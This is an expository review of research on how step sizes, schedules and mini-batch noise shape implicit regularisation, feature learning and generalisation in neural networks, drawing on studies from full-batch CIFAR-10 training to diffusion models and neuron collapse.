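In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) asked whether full-batch training with the right penalty could match ordinary training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual random flips and crops. The table shows how test accuracy rose as they changed the full-batch procedure. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

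| Procedure | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer run, larger steps | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, step size doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Geiping and colleagues took the penalty from Smith and colleagues' formula and computed it over fixed blocks of images so that it added no randomness. Adding it to ordinary mini-batch training barely changed the accuracy, which was 95.81%. This suggests that the penalty replaces an effect that mini-batches already have, since a generally useful penalty should have helped mini-batch training too.

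They also removed the randomness from the image alterations by preparing ten altered copies of the dataset. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for mini-batch training on the same copies. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while mini-batch training reached 84.32% at the default settings and 90.07% after tuning. So on CIFAR-10, a network can generalise about as well without gradient noise.

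The experiment provides much less evidence about the schedule. The first full-batch run made 1/390 as many updates as the mini-batch run at the same step sizes, so its intrinsic time was 1/390 as long. Stopping too early could explain much of the initial 20-point gap. The longer run had about 50 times the intrinsic time of the first and closed more than half the gap without any new penalty.

The successful runs also kept a carefully chosen schedule, in which the step size rose to 0.8 over 400 steps and then followed a cosine down to 0.2. The limit on gradient length further adjusted this schedule by shrinking the step whenever the gradient was large. Even the explicit penalty's coefficient, η/4, followed the current step size. Doubling the step size helped only with the penalty, and slightly lowered accuracy without it. Geiping and colleagues replaced the noise, but they didn't show that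 a penalty can replace the schedule.

Noise can still matter for other optimisers. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) examines sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and so moves every weight by the same amount. On a problem whose true solution has few non-zero weights, full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss, but its solution was dense and generalised poorly. Small batches recovered the sparse solution, and so did adding noise to full-batch updates. For ResNet-18, by contrast, Geiping and colleagues found that simple injected noise couldn't close the gap.

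### Convex problems without a matching penalty

If every schedule were equivalent to some penalty, one could study the penalty instead of the schedule. Early stopping in least squares is exactly equivalent to a penalty. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) asked whether some function r, fixed in advance, could explain the solutions that training reaches. They studied stochastic convex optimisation, where each example has a convex loss and training uses each example once. If r could explain the solutions, no other weights should have both a training loss at least as low and a clearly lower value of r than those solutions.

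Their main counterexample has two weights, p and q, and gradient descent starts with both at zero. The loss is

½[p² + p(q − 1) + (q − 1)²] if p < (1 − q)/2, and ⅜(q − 1)² otherwise

Every point with q = 1 and p ≥ 0 is a minimum. The closest one to the start has p = 0, but the first step increases both p and q. Once p reaches (1 − q)/2, its gradient is zero and it stops changing. It ends at about 0.19 with tiny steps, 0.25 with a step size of 0.5, and 0.5 with a step size of 1. The step size therefore determines which minimum training reaches, even though the loss is convex and there is no noise.

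On the simpler loss ½(q − 1)², training always ends at p = 0. The points with p = 0 and p = 0.25 are minima of both losses. If r explains the choice of p = 0 on the simpler loss, it can't be higher there than at p = 0.25. If r also explains the choice of p = 0.25 on the other loss, it can't be higher there than at p = 0, so r must be equal at the two points. But a strongly convex penalty, such as the squared size of the weights, is always lower between two points where it is equal. The weights in between fit just as well and have a lower penalty, so such a penalty can't explain both choices.

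Dauber and colleagues extend this argument to any penalty fixed in advance, apart from a few degenerate kinds. They also show that no strongly convex penalty works, even one that depends on the data distribution, if the number of parameters is at least about a tenth of the number of examples. In their example, chance features of the sample lead training to widely separated solutions that fit equally well.

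Other data-dependent penalties remain possible but may explain very little. In another example, Dauber and colleagues consider all the weights that do at least as well as the trained ones on both the training loss and the penalty. For any penalty, this set is so large that choosing from it by training loss alone could overfit badly on some other convex problem. Knowing the penalty is therefore not enough to predict good generalisation. Their results leave open whether strongly convex penalties can work when examples far outnumber parameters.

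Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) object that the difference between training and the penalised fit may be vanishingly small in some of these examples. When the loss is convex for every data point, ridge regularisation already learns at the best possible rate, so a penalty would do as well as training even if the two are not equivalent.

They therefore construct problems where it doesn't. Only the expected loss has to be convex, not the loss on each example. Each example has a random string x of zeros and ones and a sign y that is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Its loss is y times the distance between the weights w and a target, counting only the coordinates where x is 1. Positive signs are more common, so the expected loss is lowest when w equals the target.

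With n examples and more than 2ⁿ coordinates, some coordinate is likely to be 1 in every negative example and 0 in every positive one. Increasing the weight on that coordinate lowers the training loss but raises the expected loss. A squared penalty strong enough to keep this weight small also pulls the other weights away from the target. For any penalty chosen in advance, Kale and colleagues construct a problem of this type where the penalised fit has an excess error that more data doesn't remove, even when the penalty's strength is tuned on the sample.

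One pass of stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 1/√n has an excess error of order 1/√n on the same problems. Each example is new when training reaches it, so on average its gradient matches that of the expected loss. As in the least-squares comparison by Wu and colleagues, the advantage comes mainly from using each example once rather than from the schedule. A variant of these problems needs only about as many dimensions as examples. Kale and colleagues also build a small ReLU network on which one pass succeeds and minimising the training loss fails, but the network's first layer has an unusual restricted form.

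### Adam under different schedules

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about schedules. It studies Adam on classification problems with networks in which multiplying every weight by z multiplies the output by z^L, where L is the number of layers. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by growing the weights, so the question is which direction the weights settle into. Researchers commonly describe this direction by its margin, the smallest output in favour of a correct label after rescaling the weights to a standard size. The direction with the largest margin depends on how size is measured.

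They consider step sizes proportional to t^α. The table gives their results for three layers.

| Schedule | What Adam maximises |
|---|---|
| Decays faster than t^(−0.67) | The margin relative to the largest weight |
| Between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | The same margin, if the gradient's direction settles and no entry vanishes |
| Decays more slowly, or is constant | A margin that depends on the individual run |

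For L layers, the boundaries are at exponents of 1/L − 1 and 1/L − ½. A constant step size falls in the last group when L > 2.

Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. If the learning rate decays quickly, the gradients shrink more slowly than old terms fade from this average, so the average reflects recent gradients and Adam behaves like sign descent. If the learning rate decays more slowly, the squared gradients shrink about as fast as the old terms fade, so large gradients from early in training influence the average indefinitely. These early gradients determine how strongly Adam scales each weight relative to the others, which makes the final direction depend on where training started.

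Gronich and Vardi prove that no convex function except a constant can describe all of these final directions for deep linear networks. For linear networks with one unit per layer, the result also covers non-convex functions. They also prove that each slow-decay run favours a small weighted sum of squares, but the weights come from the run's own early gradients, so the penalty can't be written down before the run.

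The proofs assume full-batch training in continuous time, a loss that goes to zero, and an Adam without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. With that constant, all schedules should eventually lead toward the same type of margin. But in experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images, the networks trained with fast-decay schedules still ended with the largest margins relative to their largest weight, even with the constant at its usual value of 10⁻⁸. This is good evidence that the schedule changes which solutions Adam tends to find, though only for very long training on data the network can fit perfectly.

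### Penalties that hold for part of a run

A penalty can always be invented after the fact. Kale and colleagues point out that a function that is zero at the trained weights and enormous everywhere else would reproduce the result of any training procedure on a given dataset. A useful penalty has to predict something about a run that hasn't happened yet, and the counterexamples show that no single formula does this for every problem.

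Penalties that hold over a few steps are still possible. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) derives them for short sequences of mini-batch steps. One term is lower when the current gradient agrees with the gradient at the previous step, so the penalty depends on recent parameters and batches and has to be recalculated as the run continues.

These local penalties don't always combine into a single global penalty. Damian and colleagues show that for general gradient noise, the weighting of the Hessian's eigenvalues depends on the current position. They give an example where mini-batch training cycles forever, which descent on a fixed loss can't do. Label noise avoids this problem because it matches the curvature near solutions that fit the data. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017)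 had already described such cycles and reported noise concentrated in about 1% of the possible directions.

For Adam, the effect can change sign. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, find that Adam's memory of past gradients can favour sharper solutions. A longer memory of squared gradients strengthens this tendency when batches are large but can counteract it when they are small.

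The strength of the hidden penalty follows the step size, so a run whose step size decays to zero ends with almost no penalty. Any lasting effect has to come from where the earlier, larger steps left the weights. A constant explicit penalty, by contrast, acts until the end and can keep the training loss higher than it would be under the decaying schedule alone. The closest explicit substitute is a penalty whose coefficient follows the schedule, as in Geiping and colleagues' experiment, but this still requires choosing a schedule.

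## When larger steps widen the set of learnable functions

In a wide network, small steps can restrict the learnable functions more than large steps do, because small steps leave the network's features almost exactly as they were at initialisation. This can happen even though large steps limit sharpness and add a hidden penalty.

### How small steps freeze the features

While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, a network's output is approximately linear in them:

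f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) gives how strongly the output at x responds to each weight. It is evaluated at the starting weights, so its entries act as fixed features, like the powers of x in a polynomial, and training only changes their coefficients. The least-squares analysis of early stopping applies in this kernel regime. Feature learning begins when the weights move far enough to change the features.

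Wide networks can fit data with only small changes to their hidden units. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of these changes for a deep network with N units per layer and standard random starting weights. The output is a sum of N contributions, so a step of size η on the last layer changes it by an amount proportional to ηN. With a squared loss, η therefore has to shrink like 1/N, or training diverges. At that step size, the outputs of the hidden units change by only about 1/√N. For a width of 10,000, ignoring constants, this is a change of 1%, while the change in the network's prediction does not shrink with width.

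Real networks may reach this regime at moderate widths. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) reports a drift towards kernel behaviour above a width of about 500 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

### One large step on the first layer

The effect of the step size is easiest to calculate when training changes the features only once. In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) study a network with one hidden layer. Each input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is a function of a single weighted sum of them, b*·x, plus noise. They take one gradient step on the first layer using n examples, then fit the second layer by ridge regression on n new ones. d, n and the number of hidden units all grow in proportion.

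Without the gradient step, the hidden units compute random features. With this much data, ridge regression on random features can learn only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts like extra noise.

The gradient step moves the weights of all hidden units in nearly the same direction, b, the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples. If the target has a linear part, b is a noisy estimate of b*. With 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, as in one of the paper's simulations, the cosine of the angle between b and b* is about 0.79.

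Unit j moves by an amount proportional to ηaⱼ, where aⱼ is its starting weight in the second layer and has a size of about 1/√n. Its output on an input x therefore gains terms proportional to

(ηaⱼ)ᵏ (b·x)ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The k-th term is a polynomial feature of degree k that all the units share. Whether ridge regression can use it depends on the singular values of the feature matrix, which contains the units' outputs, with one row per example and one column per unit. Each singular value measures the strength of a separate pattern in the matrix. For random features, the singular values form a continuous bulk that extends to about √n. The k-th term adds a single pattern of strength about n(η/√n)ᵏ, because its entries vary together across the whole matrix. Its singular value rises above the bulk as a spike when η grows faster than n^((k−1)/(2k)).

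The table gives the resulting ranges for a step size of nᵅ. The last column ignores constants.

| Exponent α | Spikes | Highest degree | Step size for a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 32 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 32 to 100 |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 | 3 | 100 to 178 |
| 3/8 to 2/5 | 4 | 4 | 178 to 251 |

With a constant step size (α = 0), the network still learns only the linear part of the target. As α approaches 1/2, the number of spikes grows without limit.

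Moniri and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large n, the test error is constant within each range and jumps at the boundaries. Doubling the step size therefore has no effect unless it changes the exponent. They also calculate how much the test error drops in the first two ranges. The extra drop in the second range is proportional to the fourth power of the target's linear strength times the square of its quadratic strength. If the target has no linear part, the error doesn't drop in either range, because b then contains no information about b*.

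A simulation with 500 hidden units compared two targets with the same linear part and the same total variance. The rest of one target was noise, and the rest of the other was a quadratic term. The two errors fell together for α below 1/4 and separated for α between 1/4 and 1/3, where the network could learn more only from the quadratic target.

This larger step enlarges the set of functions the network can learn from a given sample. The spikes are added to the random features rather than replacing them, so the second layer can still use everything it could before. The gain depends on the amount of data, since random features can also learn quadratic functions from about d² examples.

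However, the step doesn't make the network better at fitting noise. Pure-noise labels have no linear part, and the formula of Moniri and colleagues gives no reduction in training loss for them. This result depends on training the two layers on separate examples. A step can therefore add useful functions without raising the capacity that random-label experiments measure.

### Several steps, and exact errors

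Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that a single step finds only one direction when the number of examples is proportional to d, even if the target depends on several. Finding several in one step takes at least about d² examples.

More steps, each on a new batch of about d examples, can find further directions through what Dandi and colleagues call a staircase. Take the target z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are two of the inputs. The first step finds z₁ from the linear term. For any fixed value of z₁, the target is linear in z₂, so the second step can find z₂. The target z₁ + z₂z₃ has no staircase. Fixing z₁ leaves the product z₂z₃, which has no linear term, so no finite number of these steps finds z₂ or z₃.

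Steps must be large to widen the set of learnable functions. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) analyses two steps of sizes η₁ = N^α₁ and η₂ = N^α₂, where N is the number of hidden units. If α₁ + α₂ < 1/2, the second step contributes no new kind of direction. In that case, when both steps use the same data, the familiar rule that only the sum of the step sizes matters holds, and the result matches one step of size η₁ + η₂ up to a negligible error.

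The rule fails for larger steps, where the second step can add as many as α₂/(1/2 − α₁) new directions, rounded down, if the activation function is a polynomial of high enough degree. With exponents α₁ = 0.40 and α₂ = 0.35, the formula gives three. Reversing the order gives two, although the step sizes have the same sum. So in this model, a schedule that starts with the larger step can make more features available.

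Reusing the data also matters. Moniri and Hassani consider the target z³ − 3z, which has no linear part under Gaussian inputs. In a simulation with 40,000 examples and 14,000 inputs, the second step found the right direction when it reused the first batch, but not when it used a fresh one. The first step partly memorises each label, so a second step on the same examples can respond to the cube of the label, which does have a linear part. Memorising labels exposes a useful pattern here, whereas it blocked one in the least-squares example of Wu and colleagues.

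Moniri and colleagues left the case α = 1/2 open. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) treats it with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. The paper writes this step size as proportional to d because it scales the gradient differently. At this step size, the network can learn any function along the direction b, not just a polynomial of limited degree, but it remains linear in all other directions.

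In the formulas, a larger step strengthens the spike but doesn't align it better with the true direction. That alignment depends on the number of examples. For a tanh target and 2.5 examples per input, the cosine between the spike's direction and the true direction is about 0.84 at any step size. The step also adds random variation to the rest of the first layer, with variance proportional to η². More data reduces this variation, so a step that works well with many examples may be too noisy with few.

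Non-linear units are important to these results. According to *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), one gradient step in a deep linear network helps only if the inputs vary strongly along a direction aligned with the target. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, feature learning of any strength does no better than a well-tuned ridge regression.

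### Diagonal linear networks

The step size can also move a network out of the kernel regime without adding any functions. Diagonal linear networks show this by extending the two-weight model to many inputs:

f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼxⱼ

The coefficient on input j is cⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. The network can represent every linear function and nothing else, but splitting each coefficient into two weights affects which solution training finds. For small steps, cⱼ changes at a rate proportional to uⱼ² + vⱼ². If the starting weights are large, this sum hardly changes, and training behaves like ordinary least squares. If the starting weights are small, larger coefficients grow faster, which favours sparse solutions, where most coefficients are close to zero.

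Suppose the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and label 2. If u starts large and v starts at zero, gradient flow ends near the coefficients (0.8, 0.4), which have the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the example. If u starts small instead, the flow ends near (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values.

Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks*, prove that a large step size can produce the sparse behaviour even from a start where gradient flow would stay in the kernel regime. Their result needs inputs whose averages aren't zero. The argument behind the bound on bending in ReLU networks suggests why. If x̄ⱼ is the average of input j, the sharpness of an exact fit is at least Σ x̄ⱼ²(uⱼ² + vⱼ²), which is at least 2Σ x̄ⱼ²|cⱼ|. A stable solution therefore satisfies

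Σⱼ x̄ⱼ²|cⱼ| ≤ 1/η

This bounds a weighted sum of absolute values, which is small for sparse solutions. The bound disappears when every input averages zero. Nacson and colleagues prove that the restriction leads to good generalisation in a sparse regression problem.

Large steps don't always favour sparsity, though. In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023), Even, Pesme and colleagues trained these networks on 20 examples with 30 inputs each, only three of which affected the label. The inputs averaged zero, the labels had no noise, and the starting weights were small. Larger steps lowered the test loss with one example per batch but raised it with full batches. Both effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverged.

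Even and colleagues explain this with the same balancing effect as in the two-weight model, acting on each input separately. The imbalance uⱼ² − vⱼ² shrinks faster when the step size or the gradient with respect to cⱼ is larger. They prove that, for any schedule under which training converges to an exact fit, the solution is approximately the one gradient flow would reach if it started with the final, smaller imbalance. Larger steps therefore act like smaller starting weights. With Gaussian inputs, the total size of the effect depends on η/B, as the mini-batch penalty does.

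But the imbalance can shrink more for some inputs than for others, and the coefficients for which it shrinks most are penalised most. In full-batch training, the early gradients are largest on the three inputs that matter, so large steps penalise exactly the coefficients that should be large. Gradients from single examples are spread much more evenly over the inputs, so mini-batch training penalises all the coefficients about equally. In experiments, Even and colleagues observed that the first few steps largely determine this pattern, but they didn't prove it.

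The stability limit supports the same conclusion. With plenty of data and uncorrelated inputs that average zero, the network splits into separate two-weight models, and the limit becomes |cⱼ| ≤ 1/η for each coefficient. As η grows, this rules out a solution with a few large coefficients before one that spreads the same total over many. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) also cites experiments suggesting that large steps may not produce sparse features without noise.

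Larger steps therefore don't always reduce capacity. In the one-step model, a larger step adds functions that the network couldn't otherwise learn from the same data. In a diagonal network, a large step rules out some solutions without changing which functions the network can represent. Whether it rules out the bad solutions depends on the inputs, the starting weights and the batch size. When we make a claim about step size and capacity, we need to specify which functions become easier or harder to reach.

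### Step size and width in deeper networks

Whether a step counts as large also depends on the network's width. The calculation at the start of this section predicts that wide networks with standard starting weights should stop learning features, but in practice they still learn them. Haas and colleagues trace the difference to the loss function. With a squared loss, a large error produces a large gradient, which can make the next error larger still. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to each output is the predicted probability minus the label, so it never exceeds 1 in size.

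Training can then use step sizes up to about 1/√N instead of 1/N without diverging, or 0.01 instead of 0.0001 at a width of 10,000. The hidden layers after the first now change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, although the first layer's features still freeze. The raw outputs grow with width, but the probabilities and the loss remain stable.

Haas and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide and on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With plain stochastic gradient descent and cross-entropy, the best step size shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N for both kinds of model. For fully connected networks with a squared loss, it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N. The exponents differ for Adam.

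This extends the one-step result to deeper networks, where larger steps again make feature learning possible. But they also let a very wide network memorise training points sharply after a single update. Haas and colleagues leave open how the growing outputs affect generalisation.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, changes the scaling so that the features move by the same amount at every width. It starts the output weights smaller and adjusts the step size for each layer. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that in deep linear networks under μP, the step size that gives the lowest training loss after a given number of steps approaches a fixed positive value as the width grows. Under the standard scaling, this step size goes to zero. The proof doesn't cover test error.

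Engineers use μP to tune the step size on a small model and carry it over to a larger one. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites tests on Transformers with up to 10 billion parameters. However, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* cites evidence that the method works mainly early in training, and that extending it to longer runs requires changing the weight decay.

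Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, looked for the spikes in deeper networks. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a few singular values of the weight matrices separated from an almost unchanged bulk, much as in the one-step model, and the pattern was similar at widths from 256 to 2,048 under μP. On ImageNet and in language-model training, where the network has many more outputs, training reshaped the whole bulk. Counting spikes describes the new features well after one step, but it would miss much of what these larger networks learn.

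## Evidence that large constant step sizes over-regularise

In the one-input ReLU network of Qiao and colleagues, increasing the step size first lowered the test error and then raised it. Researchers have since looked for both effects in other models, using several measures of how simple the trained model is.

### Diffusion models that don't copy their training data

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To learn this, a network trains on examples with added noise and learns which way to move each noisy point. Suppose the data are single numbers x₁, …, xₙ and the noise has standard deviation σ. Leaving out a slight shrinkage of the data, the training loss is lowest for the function

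s*(y) = (m(y) − y)/σ²

Here m(y) is an average of the training points, weighted in proportion to exp(−(y − xᵢ)²/2σ²), so the points nearest to y dominate. A model that learned s* exactly would move every noisy point back to a training point, so it could only copy its data. Real diffusion models copy only a moderate amount, even without an explicit penalty. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taking a Big Step* that large step sizes are part of the reason.

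Their explanation is that s* bends too much to be a stable solution. With two training points at −1 and 1 and σ = 0.1, s* has a slope of −100 near either point, where m(y) is almost constant. Halfway between them, m(y) switches abruptly from one point to the other, and the slope of s* reaches 9,900. Halving σ makes this swing in slope 16 times larger.

Wu and colleagues prove a limit on bending for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, much like the one for ordinary regression. The weighted bending of a stable solution is at most 1/(2η), plus terms that vanish as the training loss goes to zero. Because the added noise smooths the loss, the Hessian exists everywhere, and the proof does not need to assume, as the regression proofs did, that no bend falls exactly on a training input.

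A near-perfect fit needs a weighted bending of order n²Δ/σ², where Δ is the smallest gap between training points. Step sizes above about 4,096σ²/(n²Δ) therefore rule out such a fit if the noise is small enough. For n = 20 points spaced 0.1 apart and noise σ = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.01. The threshold falls as the noise decreases, so any fixed step size eventually exceeds it in the last steps of denoising, where copying mostly happens.

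However, the theorem guarantees only a tiny distance from s*. If the output weights may grow as 1/σ⁶, as the paper suggests, the guaranteed gap in the loss shrinks as σ²⁰. The experiments are better evidence that the effect matters. In one, Wu and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. With a step size of 0.05, the model generated samples close to the ten training points, while with a step size of 2, the samples spread out much like the true distribution. The runs with smaller steps made proportionally more passes through the data, so a shorter intrinsic time can't explain the difference.

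The restriction helped here partly because the true distribution was simple. As the limit on bending tightens, the network can learn only a straight line, which generates a Gaussian. Samples from large-step training were close to those from a Gaussian fitted to the ten points. If the data had formed two separate clusters, the same restriction would have put samples in the empty space between them. Wu and colleagues don't claim that larger steps improve samples in general.

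### Sparser features on a loss plateau

With a large constant step size, the training loss often falls quickly and then levels off well above zero. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2023) that the network keeps getting simpler during this plateau.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the training loss can plateau forever in a model with one weight, f(x) = θ²x. If the true slope is 1 and every input is 1, a step size between 1 and 1.25 keeps θ jumping from one side of 1 to the other. In mini-batch training, gradient noise grows with the training loss, so it persists during a plateau. Its effect should then resemble that of label noise, which favours flatter solutions. They conjecture that the noise shrinks any feature the network doesn't need to fit the data.

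To test this, they measured the share of units in a layer that are active on an average example, counting units with nearly identical outputs only once. They trained DenseNet-100, a deep convolutional network, on three image datasets with a batch size of 256 and no explicit penalty. Near the end of the network, this share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, test error in the basic setup was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. These runs warmed up the step size and later reduced it, but the share of active units fell during the large-step phase. The researchers leave open whether the sparser features caused the better accuracy.

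A smaller experiment shows how easily a large step size can restrict training too much. A ReLU network with 100 neurons was trained to fit 12 points on a curve, with a step size that rose for half the run and then dropped. With a warm-up factor of 400, the network learned a simple function with few bends that fitted all the points. With a factor of 500, it couldn't fit them all even after the step size dropped, and the training loss stayed at about 0.3. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this over-regularisation and conclude that the set of functions training searches depends on the schedule.

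### Shortcuts and exceptions

A restriction can also help by changing which patterns a network relies on. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues studied data with a misleading shortcut in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). In Colored MNIST, each digit usually has its own colour, but 2.5% of the training images don't follow this pattern, and colour doesn't help identify the digits in the test images. In Double MNIST, each image has two digits, and the brighter one is the shortcut.

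Each network was trained at a constant step size, without an explicit penalty, until it classified every training image correctly. A second measure was how much of the test accuracy remained after 10% to 90% of the neurons or filters were removed. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the step sizes tested. Both measures generally rose with the step size.

| Data and network | Step sizes | Test accuracy | Average share kept after pruning |
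|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 73% to 76% | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68% to 92% | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 56% to 86% | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42% to 96% | 0.23 to 0.50 |

The step size mattered far more for the ResNets than for the fully connected network. Every network fitted its whole training set, so large steps changed which fitting solution training tended to find without preventing the networks from memorising the exceptions.

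Barsbey and colleagues suggest that the exceptions to the shortcut cause this. Large steps quickly increase the size of the network's outputs, which makes its wrong predictions more confident. Suppose a two-class network follows the shortcut, so it is wrong on 2.5% of examples. Those mistakes account for about 10% of the cross-entropy loss if its outputs favour the chosen class by a margin of 1, and 95% if the margin is 5. The gradient then comes mostly from the examples that contradict the shortcut.

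Sparse activations probably did not cause the better accuracy, because accuracy and compressibility began to improve at step sizes too small to produce them. The experiments can't show where the restriction starts to do harm, because the researchers stopped raising the step size once the test accuracy of any run dropped by more than 25%.

Extra weight on exceptions is useful when their labels are correct, but Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, found that large steps can also speed up the fitting of wrong labels. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using full batches, a squared loss and a step size of 0.01. When a run reached the edge of stability, they copied it and halved the copy's step size, which moved the copy away from the edge. They then compared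 the two runs at equal intrinsic time.

The researchers tracked four groups of 50 images. The run that stayed at the edge of stability was faster at fitting mislabelled images and artificial outliers, which the researchers made by shifting images away from the other class. It was slower at fitting typical images and those near the boundary between the classes. It fitted a group faster if the group's gradients pointed along the sharpest direction of the loss and stayed large. When the researchers shifted the outliers equally far but in random directions, most of the speed advantage on them disappeared. With cross-entropy loss, the run fitted only the mislabelled images faster.

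This is evidence against the idea that large steps always limit the fitting of noise. It doesn't contradict the limits on stable solutions, which concern where training can settle rather than how fast it fits each example. The effect weakened with more classes. In a single run, there were signs that it can improve robustness to deliberately altered images when boundary images are the group that gains.

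### Neurons that collapse

Mini-batch noise can completely remove a real pattern from the learned function, as in the two-weight model f(x) = abx. Suppose every input is 1 and the label is equally likely to be 1.1 or −0.9, so the best slope is 0.1. Training uses one example at a time, with step size η, and starts with two small, equal weights. Near zero, each step multiplies both weights by either 1 + 1.1η or 1 − 0.9η.

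The weights grow on average at any step size, but a typical run depends on the product of the two factors by which a step can multiply them, since each occurs about half the time. With a step size of 0.05, the product is 1.0075, so the weights grow and the model learns a slope near 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the product is 0.85, so the weights shrink towards zero and the model learns a flat line. The product falls below 1 at a step size of about 0.2. More data wouldn't prevent this shrinkage, because the noise in each step stays the same.

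The gradient of the average loss vanishes at zero, but zero is a saddle, and moving both weights together would lower the loss. Ziyin and colleagues (2021) had already described such failures in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. The average weight over many runs is misleading because rare runs with huge growth dominate it. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) instead studies stability in terms of probability, which better describes a typical run.

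*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to larger networks. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, its gradients are also zero, so the weights stay at zero. Two identical neurons also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Near either state, the noise that would move the weights away from zero or make the neurons differ shrinks, so training can get stuck with what is effectively a smaller network.

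For two-layer linear networks, under simplifying assumptions about the noise and starting weights, they prove that training loses every pattern whose strength is below

ηζ²/2

where ζ measures the gradient noise. In the example with two weights, the strength is 0.1 and ζ is 1, which gives the same threshold of 0.2 for the step size. The rule takes no account of whether a weak pattern is real. It prevents overfitting if the weak patterns are mostly noise, and over-regularises if they aren't.

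Chen and colleagues then looked for collapsed neurons in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. After 100,000 steps, many neurons had become nearly identical, and larger step sizes usually left fewer independent ones. Changing the batch size had less consistent effects, although in the theory the strength of the attraction depends on the ratio of step size to batch size.

The collapse seems to have helped these networks. At a step size of 0.1, the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of independent neurons kept falling. The longer the researchers waited before cutting the step size to 0.01, the higher the final test accuracy.

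### A narrow band of good step sizes

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, looked for the point where larger initial steps stop helping. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes at a constant step size, then either continued with a small one or averaged the weights from several points in the run. In the main experiments they held the overall size of the weights fixed, because in a network that normalises its layers, the same step size has less effect as the weights grow.

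At small step sizes, training converged, and reducing the step size later barely changed the accuracy. The best final models came from a narrow band just above the largest step size at which training converged. Within this band, the final accuracy was about the same whichever small step size was used afterwards. The solutions were also close together, with no rise in error along a straight line between them. Above the band, the final models were worse, further apart and depended more on the later step size. At the largest step sizes, the network did no better than random guessing.

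One experiment trained networks on an artificial task with 16 features, each sufficient to classify every example, then tested them on one feature at a time. Networks trained with small steps used all the features a little but none reliably. Those trained with step sizes in the good band relied heavily on a few features, and above the band networks became worse at using any of them. Similarly, on images, networks from the good band relied most on medium-scale detail, which other research links to good generalisation, and this reliance weakened at larger step sizes.

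Earlier studies, including one by Andriushchenko and colleagues, reported that sparsity keeps increasing with the step size. Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured which input patterns the network uses, rather than how many units are active. A network can have few active units and still have learned little of use, so counting active units can miss over-regularisation.

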